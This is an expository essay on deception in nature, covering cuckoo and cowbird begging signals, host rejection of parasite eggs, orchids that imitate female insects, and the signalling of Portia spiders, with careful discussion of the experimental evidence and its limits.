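A cuckoo chick calls rapidly but gets only about as much food as a normal brood. Of the explanations Kilner and Davies (1999) considered in *How selfish is a cuckoo chick?*, the one that fitted best was that the rapid call makes up for having only one gape to display. Cuckoos did not seem to use the call to stop hosts from rejecting them, because their begging varied with hunger and served entirely to get food. They also did not need more food than a host brood, since a cuckoo grew about as fast as four reed warblers together and more slowly than a blackbird chick. It remained unclear whether cuckoos are also greedier than host chicks, because they got more food than a warbler brood relative to one measure of need but not another.

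Host parents can work harder than usual, at least for a while. Adult warblers bring more food when experimenters add chicks to their nest. Davies suggests that a cuckoo might lose by pushing its hosts to work at a rate they cannot sustain, since it depends on them for weeks. If so, the cuckoo's best signal produces a V well below the highest it could reach. A searcher that needs its target to keep functioning has a reason to stop early, unlike an attacker on an image classifier.

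Ordinary chicks could also benefit from begging more loudly, but they would gain less. A warbler chick that called like a cuckoo would bear the full burden of calling but share the extra food with its siblings, whereas a cuckoo eats all the food its calls bring. Dearborn and Lichtenstein (2002) also point out that a parasite is usually unrelated to its nestmates and to the adults that feed it, so harming them does not harm its own relatives.

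It also makes sense that the cuckoo sounds like several chicks instead of one very hungry one. A single chick can use only so much food, so parents have had little reason to evolve a response to begging beyond that point. Four chicks can use far more, so the parents' response to the sound of a brood keeps rising past the point where their response to one chick would level off.

### False mouths and red mouths

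In Japan, another parasite, Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, makes up for its missing nestmates with a visual signal. The chick grows up alone in the nest of the red-flanked bluetail, a small songbird, and has a patch of bare yellow skin on each wing that is close in colour to the inside of its mouth. Keita Tanaka and Keisuke Ueda proposed in 2005 that the chick uses these patches to imitate extra open mouths. According to Live Science's *Murder and Deceit*, the chick quivers the patches, and it received less food when the researchers painted them black. *Yellow wing-patch of a nestling Horsfield's hawk cuckoo Cuculus fugax induces miscognition* (Tanaka, Morimoto and Ueda, 2005) describes hosts mistaking the patch for an open mouth.

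The patches are crude copies of a mouth, and the darkness of the nest probably helps them work. They are also good evidence that parents respond to the number of mouths, because painting over a patch removes a false mouth without changing the chick's size.

The evidence for mouth colour is weaker. Biologists long thought that the bright red gape of a young common cuckoo was a supernormal stimulus. For *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999) reddened the mouths of nestling robins, dunnocks and reed warblers, all common hosts. Parents gave the reddened chicks no more food than the other chicks in the nest. Reddening every mouth in a reed warbler brood did not raise the feeding rate either.

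These experimenters had chosen a red that looked right to people, but birds also see ultraviolet light, so human vision was an incomplete surrogate model of bird vision. Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2011), in *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos*, modelled how the hawk-cuckoo's signals would look to a bird. The chick's signals, especially its wing patches, were easier to see than the mouths of host chicks, and they differed in hue mainly because they reflected more ultraviolet. These measurements make a colour effect plausible for the hawk-cuckoo, but nobody had yet tested whether host parents give more food in response to the exaggerated colour. For the common cuckoo, the experiments with three of its hosts are still evidence against such an effect.

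### Cowbirds that reach higher

The brown-headed cowbird, a North American brood parasite, often grows up beside its hosts' own chicks and takes most of the food. Lichtenstein and Sealy (1998), in *Nestling competition, rather than supernormal stimulus*, studied cowbird chicks in the nests of yellow warblers, which are much smaller. The cowbirds begged more intensely than the warbler chicks, but how high a chick reached had the most effect on whether it was fed. When both reached the same height, the cowbird was no more likely to get the food.

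Parents that feed whichever chick reaches highest do well enough when all the chicks are their own. The cowbird benefits from this rule because it is big, so it exploits its hosts without offering a stimulus outside the range of ordinary begging. Dearborn (1998) likewise found no evidence that cowbirds in indigo bunting nests got food through novel begging behaviour. He suggests that the buntings' own chicks could get more food by exaggerating their begging, but that the risk of attracting predators may prevent this.

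Even the cowbird's intense begging may not have evolved for parasitism. Rivers, Blundell and colleagues (2013), in *The exaggerated begging behaviour of an obligate avian brood parasite*, compared cowbirds with red-winged blackbirds, close relatives that raise their own young. They placed chicks of both species in the nests of two cowbird hosts, either alone in a Bell's vireo nest or beside two host chicks in a dickcissel nest. When the chicks were five days old, the researchers took them to a laboratory, fed them and then tapped the artificial nest every ten minutes for 90 minutes to imitate a parent landing. Cowbirds were no quicker to beg than blackbirds, and their posture, call rate and loudness were similar or less intense.

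The blackbirds may have begged harder because they were in poorer condition. Blackbirds may also have evolved intense begging because they face strong competition in their own nests. In that case, an ordinary blackbird chick placed in another bird's nest would already beg like a parasite, and its begging would have needed little further evolution to exploit a host.

A parasite that grows up alone has a harder task because it must get enough food without the help of host chicks (Rivers et al., 2014). In a shared nest, the host chicks' begging helps bring food that the cowbird can take.

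### Calls that work on strangers

A call that raises feeding in one species may do so in another if both use the same feeding rule. Gloag and Kacelnik (2013), in *Host manipulation via begging call structure in the brood-parasitic shiny cowbird*, tested this with a South American cowbird that uses many hosts. Its chicks make a trembling call of repeated syllables, quite unlike the single chips of young house wrens, one of its hosts. They played both calls at wren nests, at the same loudness and number of calls per minute. The wrens brought more food when they heard the cowbird call.

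Further tests showed that each syllable of a cowbird's call had the same effect on the parents as one wren call, so a five-syllable call would work like five wren calls. Great tits, which have no history with brood parasites, responded in much the same way as the wrens. The cowbird's call therefore works even on a species that did not influence its evolution, probably because many birds feed their chicks faster when they hear more calls.

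The shiny cowbird's call works better on some hosts than on others. The baywing, another South American songbird, hosts both the shiny cowbird and the screaming cowbird, and screaming cowbird chicks sound almost exactly like baywing chicks. *Host provisioning behavior favors mimetic begging calls in a brood-parasitic cowbird* (Ursino, Gloag and colleagues, 2018) reports that baywings brought more food in response to screaming cowbird calls than to shiny cowbird calls. A parasite with many hosts seems to do well with a call that works moderately on all of them, while a specialist can gain from matching its host's chicks more closely.

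Evidence is mixed on whether the common cuckoo's calls work on birds it rarely or never parasitises. Red-winged blackbirds, which live in America and have no history with the cuckoo, brought more food when they heard cuckoo calls than during silence, and about as much as when they heard their own species' chicks. Barn swallows responded differently in a playback experiment by Tian and colleagues in north-eastern China, where the swallow is a rare host. An earlier survey there found no cuckoos in 349 nests, although the researchers then saw one case in a nearby village each year from 2021 to 2024.

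Researchers fastened a loudspeaker near each nest when the chicks were 12 or 13 days old and filmed the parents for an hour under each treatment. They tested 17 nests in 2019 and another 28 in 2021, using silence, swallow calls and the calls of cuckoos raised by oriental reed warblers. In 2023 they added the calls of a cuckoo raised by swallows, and tested 48 nests with silence, 43 with swallow calls and 45 with each kind of cuckoo call.

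Males made fewer feeding visits when they heard either kind of cuckoo call than when they heard silence or swallow chicks. Females made fewer visits only when they heard the warbler-raised cuckoos. Tian and colleagues suggest that males may be better at recognising the foreign calls, or that females may make up for their partners' reduced effort.

The evidence that cuckoo calls reduce feeding has two flaws. The silent hour always came first, so the later drop could partly reflect disturbance or fatigue. The other treatments came in random order, which makes the comparison with swallow calls fairer, but the swallow calls were also the loudest, averaging 65.8 decibels against 62.3 for the warbler-raised cuckoos and 59.5 for the swallow-raised one. Together, these flaws could produce the whole pattern if visits fell after the first hour and only the loud swallow calls offset the fall.

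If these parents respond to extra voices, they should have fed more when they heard swallow chick calls. The calls made no significant difference to females, or to males when the researchers analysed 2023 separately from the earlier years, so the playbacks may have been a weak test of any begging call. All the calls of swallow-raised cuckoos also came from one chick, about 20 days old, which the researchers recorded on a mobile phone.

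The swallow study counted visits but did not measure food, and more visits do not always bring more food. In another experiment, great reed warblers that heard recordings of a hungry cuckoo visited more often but brought smaller prey, so the total volume of food did not change. The swallow study still gives good reason to doubt that cuckoo calls work on every songbird, but it does not show that a cuckoo would starve in a swallow's nest. Swallows have raised cuckoo chicks until the chicks could fly.

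Some chicks can adapt their calls to suit an unfamiliar host. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, an Australian species, usually parasitises the superb fairy-wren. Langmore, Maurer and Kilner (2008, *Socially Acquired Host-Specific Mimicry and the Evolution of Host Races*) moved its eggs to the nests of buff-rumped thornbills. The chicks first called like fairy-wren chicks. Their calls then became more variable and quickly came to resemble those of young thornbills, because the foster parents' responses shaped them. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* reports that the calls changed in both length and frequency range.

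A single bronze-cuckoo chick can try variants of its call and keep the ones that bring food. This is a much faster search than natural selection, which favours effective calls only through the survival of many chicks. The chick also starts from a call that evolved to work on a similar bird, so it only needs to adjust that call.

### The cost of suspicion

Hosts could protect themselves by refusing to feed odd-looking chicks or throwing out odd-looking eggs. But they would sometimes destroy their own young, and how often depends on how common parasites are.

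On the reserve where Tian and colleagues worked, cuckoos had parasitised 62 of 373 oriental reed warbler nests, or 16.6 per cent. Before a parent notices any cue, the odds that its nest holds a parasite are therefore 0.166 to 0.834, or about 1 to 5. Suppose the parent then notices a cue that is five times as likely to come from a parasite as from its own young. The cue multiplies those odds by five, making them almost exactly even, so rejection would be right about half the time.

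If only 0.1 per cent of nests have a parasite, the same cue raises the probability to 0.5 per cent. A parent that acted on it would harm its own young about 200 times for every parasite it removed. The cue is equally informative in both places, but it is worth acting on only where parasites are common or where a mistake does very little harm. A rare parasite can therefore exploit a host that could in principle detect it.

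Davies works out the threshold for reed warblers that find a well-matched cuckoo egg. An unparasitised nest has four eggs. A pair that accepts a cuckoo egg raises none of its own young, so if a proportion p of nests is parasitised, the average return from accepting is 4(1 − p) eggs.

Warbler pairs that reject eggs sometimes make mistakes. In a parasitised nest with three warbler eggs left, they pick out the cuckoo egg 70 per cent of the time and crack an average of 0.5 of their own eggs while removing it. That leaves 2.5 warbler eggs when they succeed and none when they fail, an average of 1.75. Davies assumes that in an unparasitised nest they wrongly remove some of their own eggs 30 per cent of the time, which reduces the average from 4 to about 3.6. If a proportion p of nests is parasitised, pairs that reject therefore keep an average of 1.75p + 3.6(1 − p) eggs.

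The two returns are equal when p is about 0.19. Below that rate, warblers do better to accept a well-matched egg, even though some will lose their whole brood. Parasitism at the fenland sites Davies studied was 22 per cent in 1985 and 9 per cent in 1986, and across Britain it was about 6 per cent. The warblers accepted 97 per cent of well-matched model eggs and 81 per cent of real cuckoo eggs.

Reed warblers reject more eggs when the risk of parasitism seems higher. When experimenters placed a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, rejection of well-matched model eggs rose to 56 per cent. At Wicken Fen, in eastern England, parasitism fell from 22 per cent in 1985 to between 2 and 6 per cent in 1995–1997, and rejection of poorly matched eggs fell from 75 to 25 per cent. The change was too fast to be genetic, so individual birds had probably adjusted their behaviour. *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler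 defence against brood parasitism* reports that, across four sites, warblers rejected model eggs more often as signs of cuckoos increased.

### Too little time, or nothing better to do

Biologists call a host's failure to defend itself evolutionary lag if rejecting the parasite would benefit the host but the ability has not yet evolved or spread. They call it an equilibrium if accepting the parasite is already the host's best available response, given the harm that mistakes can cause.

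Brown-headed cowbirds provide good evidence of lag. As farmers cleared North America's forests over the past two centuries, the cowbirds spread and reached hosts that had never encountered them. Davies describes an analysis by Hosoi and Rothstein showing that the cowbird's old hosts, in grassland and scrub, reject parasitism more strongly than its new hosts in the forest. Species that lose more young to cowbirds also reject more, but only among the old hosts. An equilibrium would not explain why this relationship appears only in the species that have had longer to adapt.

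Dunnocks in Britain may also be lagging in evolving defences. They lay plain turquoise eggs but accept the cuckoo's pale brown, spotted egg, even though they suffer about as much parasitism as species that have learned or evolved to reject foreign eggs.

Other hosts seem closer to an equilibrium, which a successful defence can help to create. As more hosts reject, fewer cuckoos survive and parasitism falls. Once it falls below the threshold, rejecting does hosts more harm than good, and the trait stops spreading before every host has it. Parasites sometimes retaliate against rejection. Davies cites experimental evidence that great spotted cuckoos destroy the broods of magpies that throw out cuckoo eggs. A magpie can raise some of its own chicks beside the cuckoo, so it may do better to accept the egg.

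Both explanations can be true, since some hosts have had little time to evolve a defence, and for others a defence would do more harm than good. Davies expects a mixture, which means that an exploit's long survival does not by itself show that the target is still evolving a defence.

Accepting a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like the host's own seems harder to explain than accepting a well-matched egg. In 1993 the biologist Arnon Lotem explained how accepting any chick in the nest could still be the best policy. Many hosts learn what their own eggs look like and reject eggs that differ. If they learned to recognise chicks in the same way, a pair whose first nest held a cuckoo would see only the cuckoo, because it had pushed everything else out. The pair would learn to treat cuckoos as its own young and would reject its real chicks in every later year.

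Lotem's argument applies less to parasites that grow up beside host chicks, because the host parents also see their own young. These parasites more often look like host chicks, as expected if their hosts had learned to discriminate. Davies wrote in 1999 that hosts of the common cuckoo never reject its chick. *Ejecting chick cheats*, however, describes growing evidence that some hosts of other parasites do reject foreign chicks, and suggests that such rejection may not be rare.

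### Forged eggs and signatures

Some hosts defend themselves by rejecting foreign eggs. European cuckoos lay at least fifteen types of egg, and each female specialises on one kind of host. Cuckoo eggs generally match host eggs more closely where the host is better at spotting foreign eggs. They do not match the dunnock's eggs at all, because the dunnock does not reject foreign eggs.

Hosts may not prefer a perfect copy of their own egg. Gerard Baerends and a colleague found that herring gulls preferred a model egg that was slightly larger and more finely speckled than their own. Davies notes that cuckoo eggs tend to differ from host eggs in the same two ways. The match suggests, but does not show, that warblers share the gulls' preference.

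Hosts can respond to egg mimicry by learning to discriminate more finely. *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* reports an experiment in which American robins' earlier experience changed whether they rejected foreign eggs, and a model of the effects of such learning over generations. In the model, more learning makes hosts less tolerant of differences between eggs and makes parasites' eggs more accurate mimics. A higher rate of parasitism also makes hosts less tolerant.

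Another defence is for each female host to lay distinctive eggs, like a signature. Suppose hosts lay twenty equally common types of egg and cuckoos lay the same twenty types in the same proportions. If each female cuckoo lays only one type and cannot tell which nests it suits, her egg will match the nest she chooses only one time in twenty, even though cuckoos as a group copy the hosts perfectly. A host needs to know only her own eggs to spot most cuckoo eggs, because no single type matches most nests.

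*When perfection isn't enough* tested this defence in the fork-tailed drongo, an African songbird whose eggs vary greatly between females. At the population level, African cuckoo eggs match drongo eggs almost perfectly in colour and pattern. The researchers placed foreign eggs in drongo nests to learn which differences the birds notice, then simulated how drongos would respond to the eggs that cuckoos actually lay. The combination of varied egg signatures and rejection was highly effective despite the cuckoo's close mimicry.

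Egg variation also reduces a host's need to detect small differences. *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* (Spottiswoode and Stevens, 2011) compared three African hosts of the cuckoo finch, a parasite that also imitates its hosts' eggs. The more varied a host's eggs were, the less discriminating it was.

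## Orchids that imitate female insects

Hundreds of orchid species have flowers that male insects try to mate with. The males carry away the pollen and get nothing in return. Cuckoos and cowbirds have a beak, a voice and much the same senses as the birds they exploit, but an orchid has no nervous system and cannot form any picture of an insect. Here V is the strength of a male's mating response to an object, and U is the effect of that response on the number of offspring he fathers. A flower can score high on V, but its U is zero at best.

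The naturalists Pouyanne, in 1917, and Edith Coleman, in 1927, independently discovered that some orchids imitate female insects. Botanists call this sexual deception. By 2005 they had described about 400 orchid species that do it, in Europe, South Africa and Australia, and suspected there were many more (Schiestl 2005, *On the success of a swindle*).

### From scent to pollen

Scent brings the male to the flower, sight guides him over the last stretch, and touch keeps him there. The flower's lip, a large petal called the labellum, often roughly matches a female in size, colour and hairiness. When the male tries to mate with it, he touches the flower's pollinia, bundles of pollen that stick to his body. In the early spider orchid of Europe, they stick to the head of a small solitary bee. In the tongue orchids of Australia, a wasp must back into the flower until the tip of its abdomen touches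 the right spot.

The male's first visit leads to pollination only if he then makes the same mistake at another flower of the same species, where the pollinia can reach the female parts. *Morphological Continua Make Poor Species*, a survey of the European bee orchids (the genus *Ophrys*), reports that the flowers have to fool a male twice and that this method succeeds much less often than offering nectar.

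Some of these orchids look remarkably like female insects to people. According to *Speciation, pattern recognition and the maximization of pollination*, the mirror orchid reproduces the shining blue wings of a female wasp, the ultraviolet light they reflect, her reddish hairs and even her middle and hind legs. But how striking a feature looks to people is a poor guide to how much it matters to the insect. One Cretan orchid, *Ophrys heldreichii*, has a bright, intricate pattern on its lip, but the males that pollinate it land just as readily on flowers without the pattern, as long as the scent is present.

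### A scent made of wax

The scent of the early spider orchid consists largely of hydrocarbons from the flower's waxy coating. Some are alkanes, plain chains of carbon with hydrogen attached, and others are alkenes, which also have a double bond in the chain. The wax on female bees' bodies contains both.

To find out which compounds in a flower's scent a male detects, chemists separate the scent into its components and pass them one at a time over his antenna while an electrode records any response. Only some of the components produce one. Schiestl, Ayasse and colleagues (2000) then put synthetic versions on dummies and offered them to male bees. Blends of alkenes drew significantly more approaches and pounces than an odourless dummy, but alkanes alone did not. Alkenes and alkanes together worked best, and they occurred in similar proportions in the flower and the bee. The orchid's leaves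 contained mostly the same compounds but in different proportions, and males respond to the proportions.

### More attractive than the local females

The orchid *Ophrys exaltata* attracts pollinators by smelling like a female of the solitary bee *Colletes cunicularius*. Vereecken and Schiestl (2008), in *The evolution of imperfect floral mimicry*, tested whether its scent is an exact copy, as selection might be expected to produce. The female's scent is a blend of about sixty chemicals. The orchid's blend was close to it but contained relatively more of three alkenes, a difference similar to those between female bees from separate populations.

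The researchers put scents on dummies and let males choose. According to Animals Behaving Badly's *Bad boy bees and prevaricating plants probably deserve each other* (2009), which relays a *New Scientist* report, males visited the scent of females from another population 50 per cent more often than that of local females, and the orchid's scent up to five times as often. The females' own blend also became more attractive when the researchers adjusted it to match the orchid's proportions, so the effect came from the proportions and not from an extra ingredient in the flower.

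The highest ratio, five to one, comes from tests in which males could choose between the two scents. A modest preference can produce a lopsided count in such a test, so the ratio does not mean that a flower alone would attract five times as many males as a female alone.

Vereecken and Schiestl explain the preference as a way to avoid inbreeding. These males patrol a small area, flying about 5 metres on average and 50 at most, so a female with a familiar scent may well be a relative. A male that favours slightly unfamiliar scents will more often mate with an unrelated female. The orchid's scent is unfamiliar enough to attract these males but similar enough to pass for a bee's.

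The results also fit a simpler explanation, that males respond more to a higher proportion of certain alkenes, whether or not the blend is new to them. Peak shift would produce such a bias. Testing males whose local females happen to smell like the orchid could separate the two explanations. These males should prefer the orchid, as other males do, if the bias is fixed, but not if the preference depends on novelty.

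Either way, the female bees could presumably make the more attractive blend, since some populations come closer to it than others. According to Vereecken, they do not because they have little to gain. Males are so numerous that nearly every female mates as soon as she emerges from the ground, while only about one flower in ten gets a visit. A small improvement in scent therefore helps an orchid much more than it helps a bee.

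The Australian orchid *Chiloglottis trapeziformis* attracts male wasps with a single compound. It produces up to 100 times as much of this compound as a female wasp does, and its lip is considerably larger than her body. Schiestl calls the flower a supernormal stimulus because the males prefer both larger females and larger amounts of scent. In a related species, *Chiloglottis trilabra*, however, the average flower stands below the height that males visit most, so something besides the males must also affect the plant's height.

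### How a plant could find the signal

Tinbergen could use the peck counts from one cardboard head to design the next. An orchid lineage gets feedback only through the seeds its flowers set, and many flowers set none. In one ten-year survey of lady's slipper orchids, which also attract insects without rewarding them, only 2 per cent of flowers produced fruit. With so little feedback, a lineage that had to evolve a bee's scent from nothing might never get started, because a flower with only a hundredth of the scent right would attract no more males than a flower with none of it.

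In *Evolution of sexual mimicry in the orchid subtribe orchidinae*, Schiestl and Cozzolino (2008) found evidence that orchids produced alkenes before some species used them to imitate female insects. They washed the lips of flowers from 20 orchid species in solvent and analysed the wax, though most of these species do not imitate females. They found alkenes in 18 of the 20, often only in traces, and mapping the compounds onto the orchids' family tree indicated that the common ancestor produced them too. Such waxes originally kept the plant from drying out. Biologists call this a preadaptation, a trait that evolved for one function and later served another.

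The four species that rely mainly on male bees made more alkenes, and more kinds of them, than the others. The table gives some of the measurements. The last column gives each amount divided by the estimated area of the lip, because bigger flowers have more wax.

| Orchid | Main pollinator | Alkenes per lip (nanograms) | Per square millimetre |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Anacamptis morio* | Female bees | 11 | 0.2 |
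| *Orchis italica* | Female bees | 29 | 0.5 |
| *Neotinea ustulata* | Flies | 46 | 2.7 |
| *Anacamptis papilionacea* | Male bees | 241 | 1.6 |
| *Ophrys sphegodes* (early spider orchid) | Male bees | 380 | 4.2 |
| *Serapias lingua* | Male bees | 1,004 | 7.9 |

Of the two *Anacamptis* species, the one that male bees pollinate has about nine times as much alkene for its size as the other. Its flowers do not look like bees, and neither do those of *Serapias*, where male bees sleep or perhaps search for females. This suggests that *Ophrys* could have evolved in small steps. A plant whose flowers have slightly more alkene attracts slightly more attention from males and sets more seed, and some of its descendants can have more alkene still. The resemblance to a bee in shape and colour can evolve later, once males are already landing on the flowers.

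Schiestl and Cozzolino call this sensory exploitation, because the males' preference for alkenes existed before the orchids made use of it. The evidence that the preference came first is stronger than the evidence for the steps that followed. Only four of the species depend on male bees, and these may count as fewer than four independent examples, because they may have inherited their high alkene output from one shared ancestor. The fly-pollinated *Neotinea* also has more alkene for its size than one of the four, although it may exploit flies in the same way, as many flies also use alkenes as mating signals.

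An orchid lineage that already makes the right class of compounds can evolve to attract a new pollinator by changing their amounts. Two closely related bee orchids, *Ophrys fusca* and *Ophrys bilunulata*, attract their pollinators with similar sets of hydrocarbons in different proportions. In southern Italy, populations of *Ophrys exaltata* differ more in the compounds that male bees can detect than in those they cannot, as expected if the bees' choices caused the differences. A single pollinated flower yields thousands of seeds, so a lineage can keep evolving even if most of its flowers fail to attract a pollinator.

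Some orchid lineages must have evolved their attractants from something other than wax. The mirror orchid attracts its wasp with less common compounds, oxo- and hydroxy acids. *Chiloglottis trapeziformis* makes a compound from a class unknown to chemists until they found it in that orchid. Nobody has traced the origins of these attractants as Schiestl and Cozzolino traced those of the alkenes.

### Rebuilding a tongue orchid's scent

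All five Australian species of tongue orchid, *Cryptostylis*, depend for pollination on the males of one wasp, *Lissopimpla excelsa*, known as the orchid dupe. Coleman showed almost a century ago that the wasps could find hidden flowers, so she knew scent was involved. Chemists who try to reproduce the scent have to find the compounds that males respond to, and they can analyse the flower to do so. One study identified an acid that made males fly up to an object scented with it, but they did not try to mate with the object.

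In *Pollination by sexual deception via pro‐pheromone mimicry?*, Phillips, van Kints and colleagues (2025) cut flowers into four sections and offered each to wasps on a skewer. The centre and tip of the lip drew about twice as many wasps as the other parts, and some males tried to mate with them. These lip sections contained two alkenes, 8-pentacosene and 8-tricosene, the second of which was also the main alkene in female wasps.

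The researchers made both alkenes, added the acid and put the mixture on a 3D-printed red plastic flower. It worked, but only in amounts of several milligrams, far more than a flower contains. They suspected that the alkenes were raw material for something else. Oxygen in the air can break an alkene at its double bond into two shorter molecules called aldehydes, which evaporate more easily. 8-Tricosene, which has 23 carbons, would give aldehydes with 8 and 15 carbons, and 8-pentacosene, which has 25, would give aldehydes with 8 and 17. The team found traces of all three aldehydes in female wasps and tested these compounds.

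| Scent on the plastic flower | Three-minute trials | Approached only | Landed | Share of landed wasps that tried to mate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid alone | 12 | 21 | 1 | 0% |
| Alkenes alone | 12 | 12 | 2 | 0% |
| Aldehydes alone | 12 | 5 | 1 | 0% |
| Acid and alkenes | 19 | 23 | 14 | 14% |
| Acid and aldehydes | 12 | 19 | 27 | 30% |

The acid attracts wasps from a distance, and the aldehydes make them land and try to mate. Neither has much effect alone. With the acid present, the aldehydes produced three times as many landings per trial as the alkenes, at about a thousandth of the dose. The number of wasps changed from day to day, so only the last two rows, which come from the same test, allow a direct comparison. The share that tried to mate is less certain than the landings, because in other tests with the acid and alkenes it ranged from 13 to 27 per cent, and the top of that range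 is close to the aldehydes' 30 per cent.

Real flowers prompt mating attempts about as often as the plastic one. In an earlier study at one of the same sites, 33 per cent of the wasps that landed in a small patch of real tongue orchids tried to mate at the first flower they visited. About three quarters then left the patch. Among those that stayed, the figure was 22 per cent at the second flower and 11 per cent at the third. The first visit is the fairest comparison with the synthetic blend, but the patch held four flower spikes and the plastic flower stood alone. The 30 per cent for the plastic flower is also based on only 8 of 27 wasps, which is compatible with a true rate from about 16 to 49 per cent. The blend can evidently trigger the whole sequence of behaviour on a piece of plastic, but it remains unclear whether it is as effective as the real flower.

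If the idea about oxygen is right, the orchid produces a stable wax that the air turns into the active signal. This would widen the range of signals the orchid can produce, since it would not need machinery for making the aldehydes. It would also explain why such a large area of the lip is attractive, because a larger surface exposes more wax to the air. Phillips and colleagues did not rule out that the flower makes the aldehydes directly. They found only small amounts of two of the three aldehydes in the flowers and none of the 8-carbon one, and they propose coating flowers with antioxidants to see whether the attraction fades.

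### What the insects lose

Tongue orchids are a clear exception to biologists' long-held assumption that sexual deception does males negligible harm. Gaskett, Winnick and Herberstein (2008), in *Orchid sexual deceit provokes ejaculation*, found that orchid dupe wasps often ejaculate on the flowers. The orchids that provoke this have the highest pollination success. A male that pounces on a bee orchid, by contrast, loses perhaps half a minute.

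In *Orchid sexual deceit affects pollinator sperm transfer* (2020), Brunton Martin, O'Hanlon and Gaskett counted an average of about 50,000 sperm per male pollinator and found that a male lost around a tenth of them in one encounter with a flower. If he lost a tenth of what remained each time and made no more, he would have 59 per cent left after five flowers. Males from places with orchids released less sperm on a flower than males that had never lived near orchids. They might have evolved to conserve sperm, they may have learned some caution, or they may simply ration sperm wherever females seem plentiful.

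A tongue orchid needs only a visit or two from any given wasp, whereas a cuckoo depends on one pair of hosts for weeks. The orchid also shares the wasps with every other orchid nearby, so a plant that harmed them less alone would lose visits by being less attractive, while its neighbours would get most of the benefit.

Female insects can suffer too, although the flowers do not deceive them. In *How an orchid harms its pollinator*, Wong and Schiestl (2002) studied the wasp that pollinates *Chiloglottis trapeziformis*. The wasp's wingless females wait for males to come to them. Males could not tell the flower's scent from a female's, but they learned to avoid places where orchids grew. A female placed among orchids therefore got fewer approaches than one on her own, and no male tried to mate with her. Larger patches of orchids reduced the approaches further. Later experiments found that a female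 can attract males again by walking a few metres out of the patch. It is not known whether this habit evolved in response to orchids, since nobody has compared these wasps with species that orchids do not exploit.

### Learned avoidance

Males defend themselves by remembering where the scent last misled them and avoiding that place. Their evaluator does not change, and it still scores the scent as high as a female's. A male loses little by staying away as long as most of the sources in that place are flowers. When a real female is sitting among them, he avoids her too, and she bears much of the loss.

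Male bees that have tried to mate with an early spider orchid remember the scent of that flower, rather than its location, and avoid it afterwards. They do not avoid other flowers, even on the same plant. Manfred Ayasse and colleagues reported in 2000 that 67 per cent of the males that visited one flower on a stem came back to try a second, which had a slightly different scent.

In the patterned *Ophrys heldreichii*, sight may serve the same purpose. In *Functional Significance of Labellum Pattern Variation in a Sexually Deceptive Orchid*, Stejskal, Streinzer and colleagues (2015) filmed ten males at flowers on Crete. Each flew in within a second and tried to mate for about 6 seconds. It then hovered a few centimetres in front of the lip for a median of 25 seconds, facing the pattern and swinging from side to side. So a male that ignores the pattern on arrival looks at it for a long time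 after being deceived.

To find out whether a bee could learn such patterns, the researchers trained honeybees to tell printed copies apart, giving them sugar water for right choices and bitter quinine for wrong ones. Eight bees learned to distinguish patterns from different plants and chose correctly more than 70 per cent of the time. Another eight, trained on patterns from flowers of a single plant, still did no better than chance after 140 choices. A male that learned one flower's pattern would therefore probably avoid every flower on that plant but might still land on neighbouring plants.

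The honeybees were an imperfect surrogate for the wild males, because they needed at least 50 decisions to learn, whereas the males lose interest after a few flowers. Stejskal and colleagues argue that males should learn faster because mistakes harm them more, but they did not test this. Flowers on one plant may also look alike only because they share genes and growing conditions.

Variation among orchids helps them deceive males, because what a male learns at one flower is less useful at the next. In cuckoo parasitism, by contrast, variation among eggs protects the hosts. Rare orchid forms should gain most, as fewer males will have met them. Experiments used an orchid that has purple and yellow forms and deceives bumblebees looking for food. Bees that found no food in one colour switched to the other, and so visited the rarer form disproportionately often. A survey of wild populations of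 the same orchid found no such advantage. The idea is sound in principle, but other factors evidently outweigh the effect in some places.

Avoidance can even help the orchid, within limits. A male that leaves quickly takes the pollen to another plant, and orchids often produce poorer seed when they fertilise themselves. In the Australian *Caladenia tentaculata*, 87 per cent of pollinations were between different plants, and the pollen travelled 15 metres on average. When researchers added nectar to a normally nectarless orchid, bees stayed longer and caused more self-pollination.

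After pollination, a flower no longer needs males. Science News' *Phew! Orchid perfume turns revolting* describes how the early spider orchid then gives off more of a substance that female bees secrete and use to line their nests. Males then visit that flower less, which leaves them free to try the plant's other flowers. The orchid thus exploits the male's evaluator in two ways, through his attraction to receptive females and his avoidance of mated ones.

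### Why the deception persists

Selection should favour males that can tell a flower from a female, so it is puzzling that so many cannot. Gaskett and colleagues point to how the orchids' pollinators reproduce. In bees, wasps and ants, fertilised eggs become daughters and unfertilised eggs become sons. A female that never mates because orchids distract the males can still have sons, which can pollinate more orchids. *Orchid sexual deceit has male wasps in a loved-up frenzy* (2008) reports a survey of about 200 insects that orchids deceive in this way, more than 90 per cent of which belong to species with this system.

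The argument explains how a population of wasps could survive heavy deception. The 90 per cent figure supports it less strongly than it appears to, because bees and wasps may be the usual victims for other reasons, such as their males' search for mates by scent. Showing that the breeding system matters would require a comparison with insects whose males search in the same way but whose females cannot produce sons without mating.

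The argument also doesn't explain why the males don't evolve resistance. An unmated female's sons have no father, so they don't add to the reproductive success of the male that wasted his sperm on a flower. A male that was better at telling flowers from females would still leave more daughters than his rivals, unless that ability had some disadvantage.

A male probably does benefit from pouncing without checking first. Females are scarce, many mate only once, and a male that stops to check may lose her to another. Suppose that finding a female is worth 1 to him and that pouncing on a flower loses him 0.01. He then gains on average by pouncing if more than one in 101 sources of the scent is a real female. If the loss is 0.1, as it might be for a wasp that wastes a tenth of his sperm, the threshold rises to one in 11. These values are invented, but they illustrate how a male can benefit from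 responding to a scent that usually comes from a flower, and why the orchid dupe wasp would gain more than most deceived males from being choosier.

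## Spiders that search for a deceptive signal by trial and error

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders from tropical Africa, Asia and Australia that eat other spiders, often in their victims' webs. A *Portia* spider can try a signal, see how its victim reacts and try another within a single hunt, whereas an orchid lineage needs many generations to test changes in its scent.

Most web-building spiders see poorly and rely on the movement and tension of their silk to sense what is happening around them. An intruder that can shake the web therefore controls much of what the resident perceives. Here V is how readily the resident approaches a vibration as if a trapped insect had caused it, and U is the meal it can expect. When *Portia* causes the vibration, there is no meal, and the approach may kill the resident.

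### Plucking another spider's web

*Portia* plucks and slaps the silk with its eight legs and two palps, the short limbs beside its mouth, and flicks its abdomen. Even if each of these eleven parts could move in only one way, they would give 2,047 combinations. Each can move in many ways, so a spider could never try every signal it can make.

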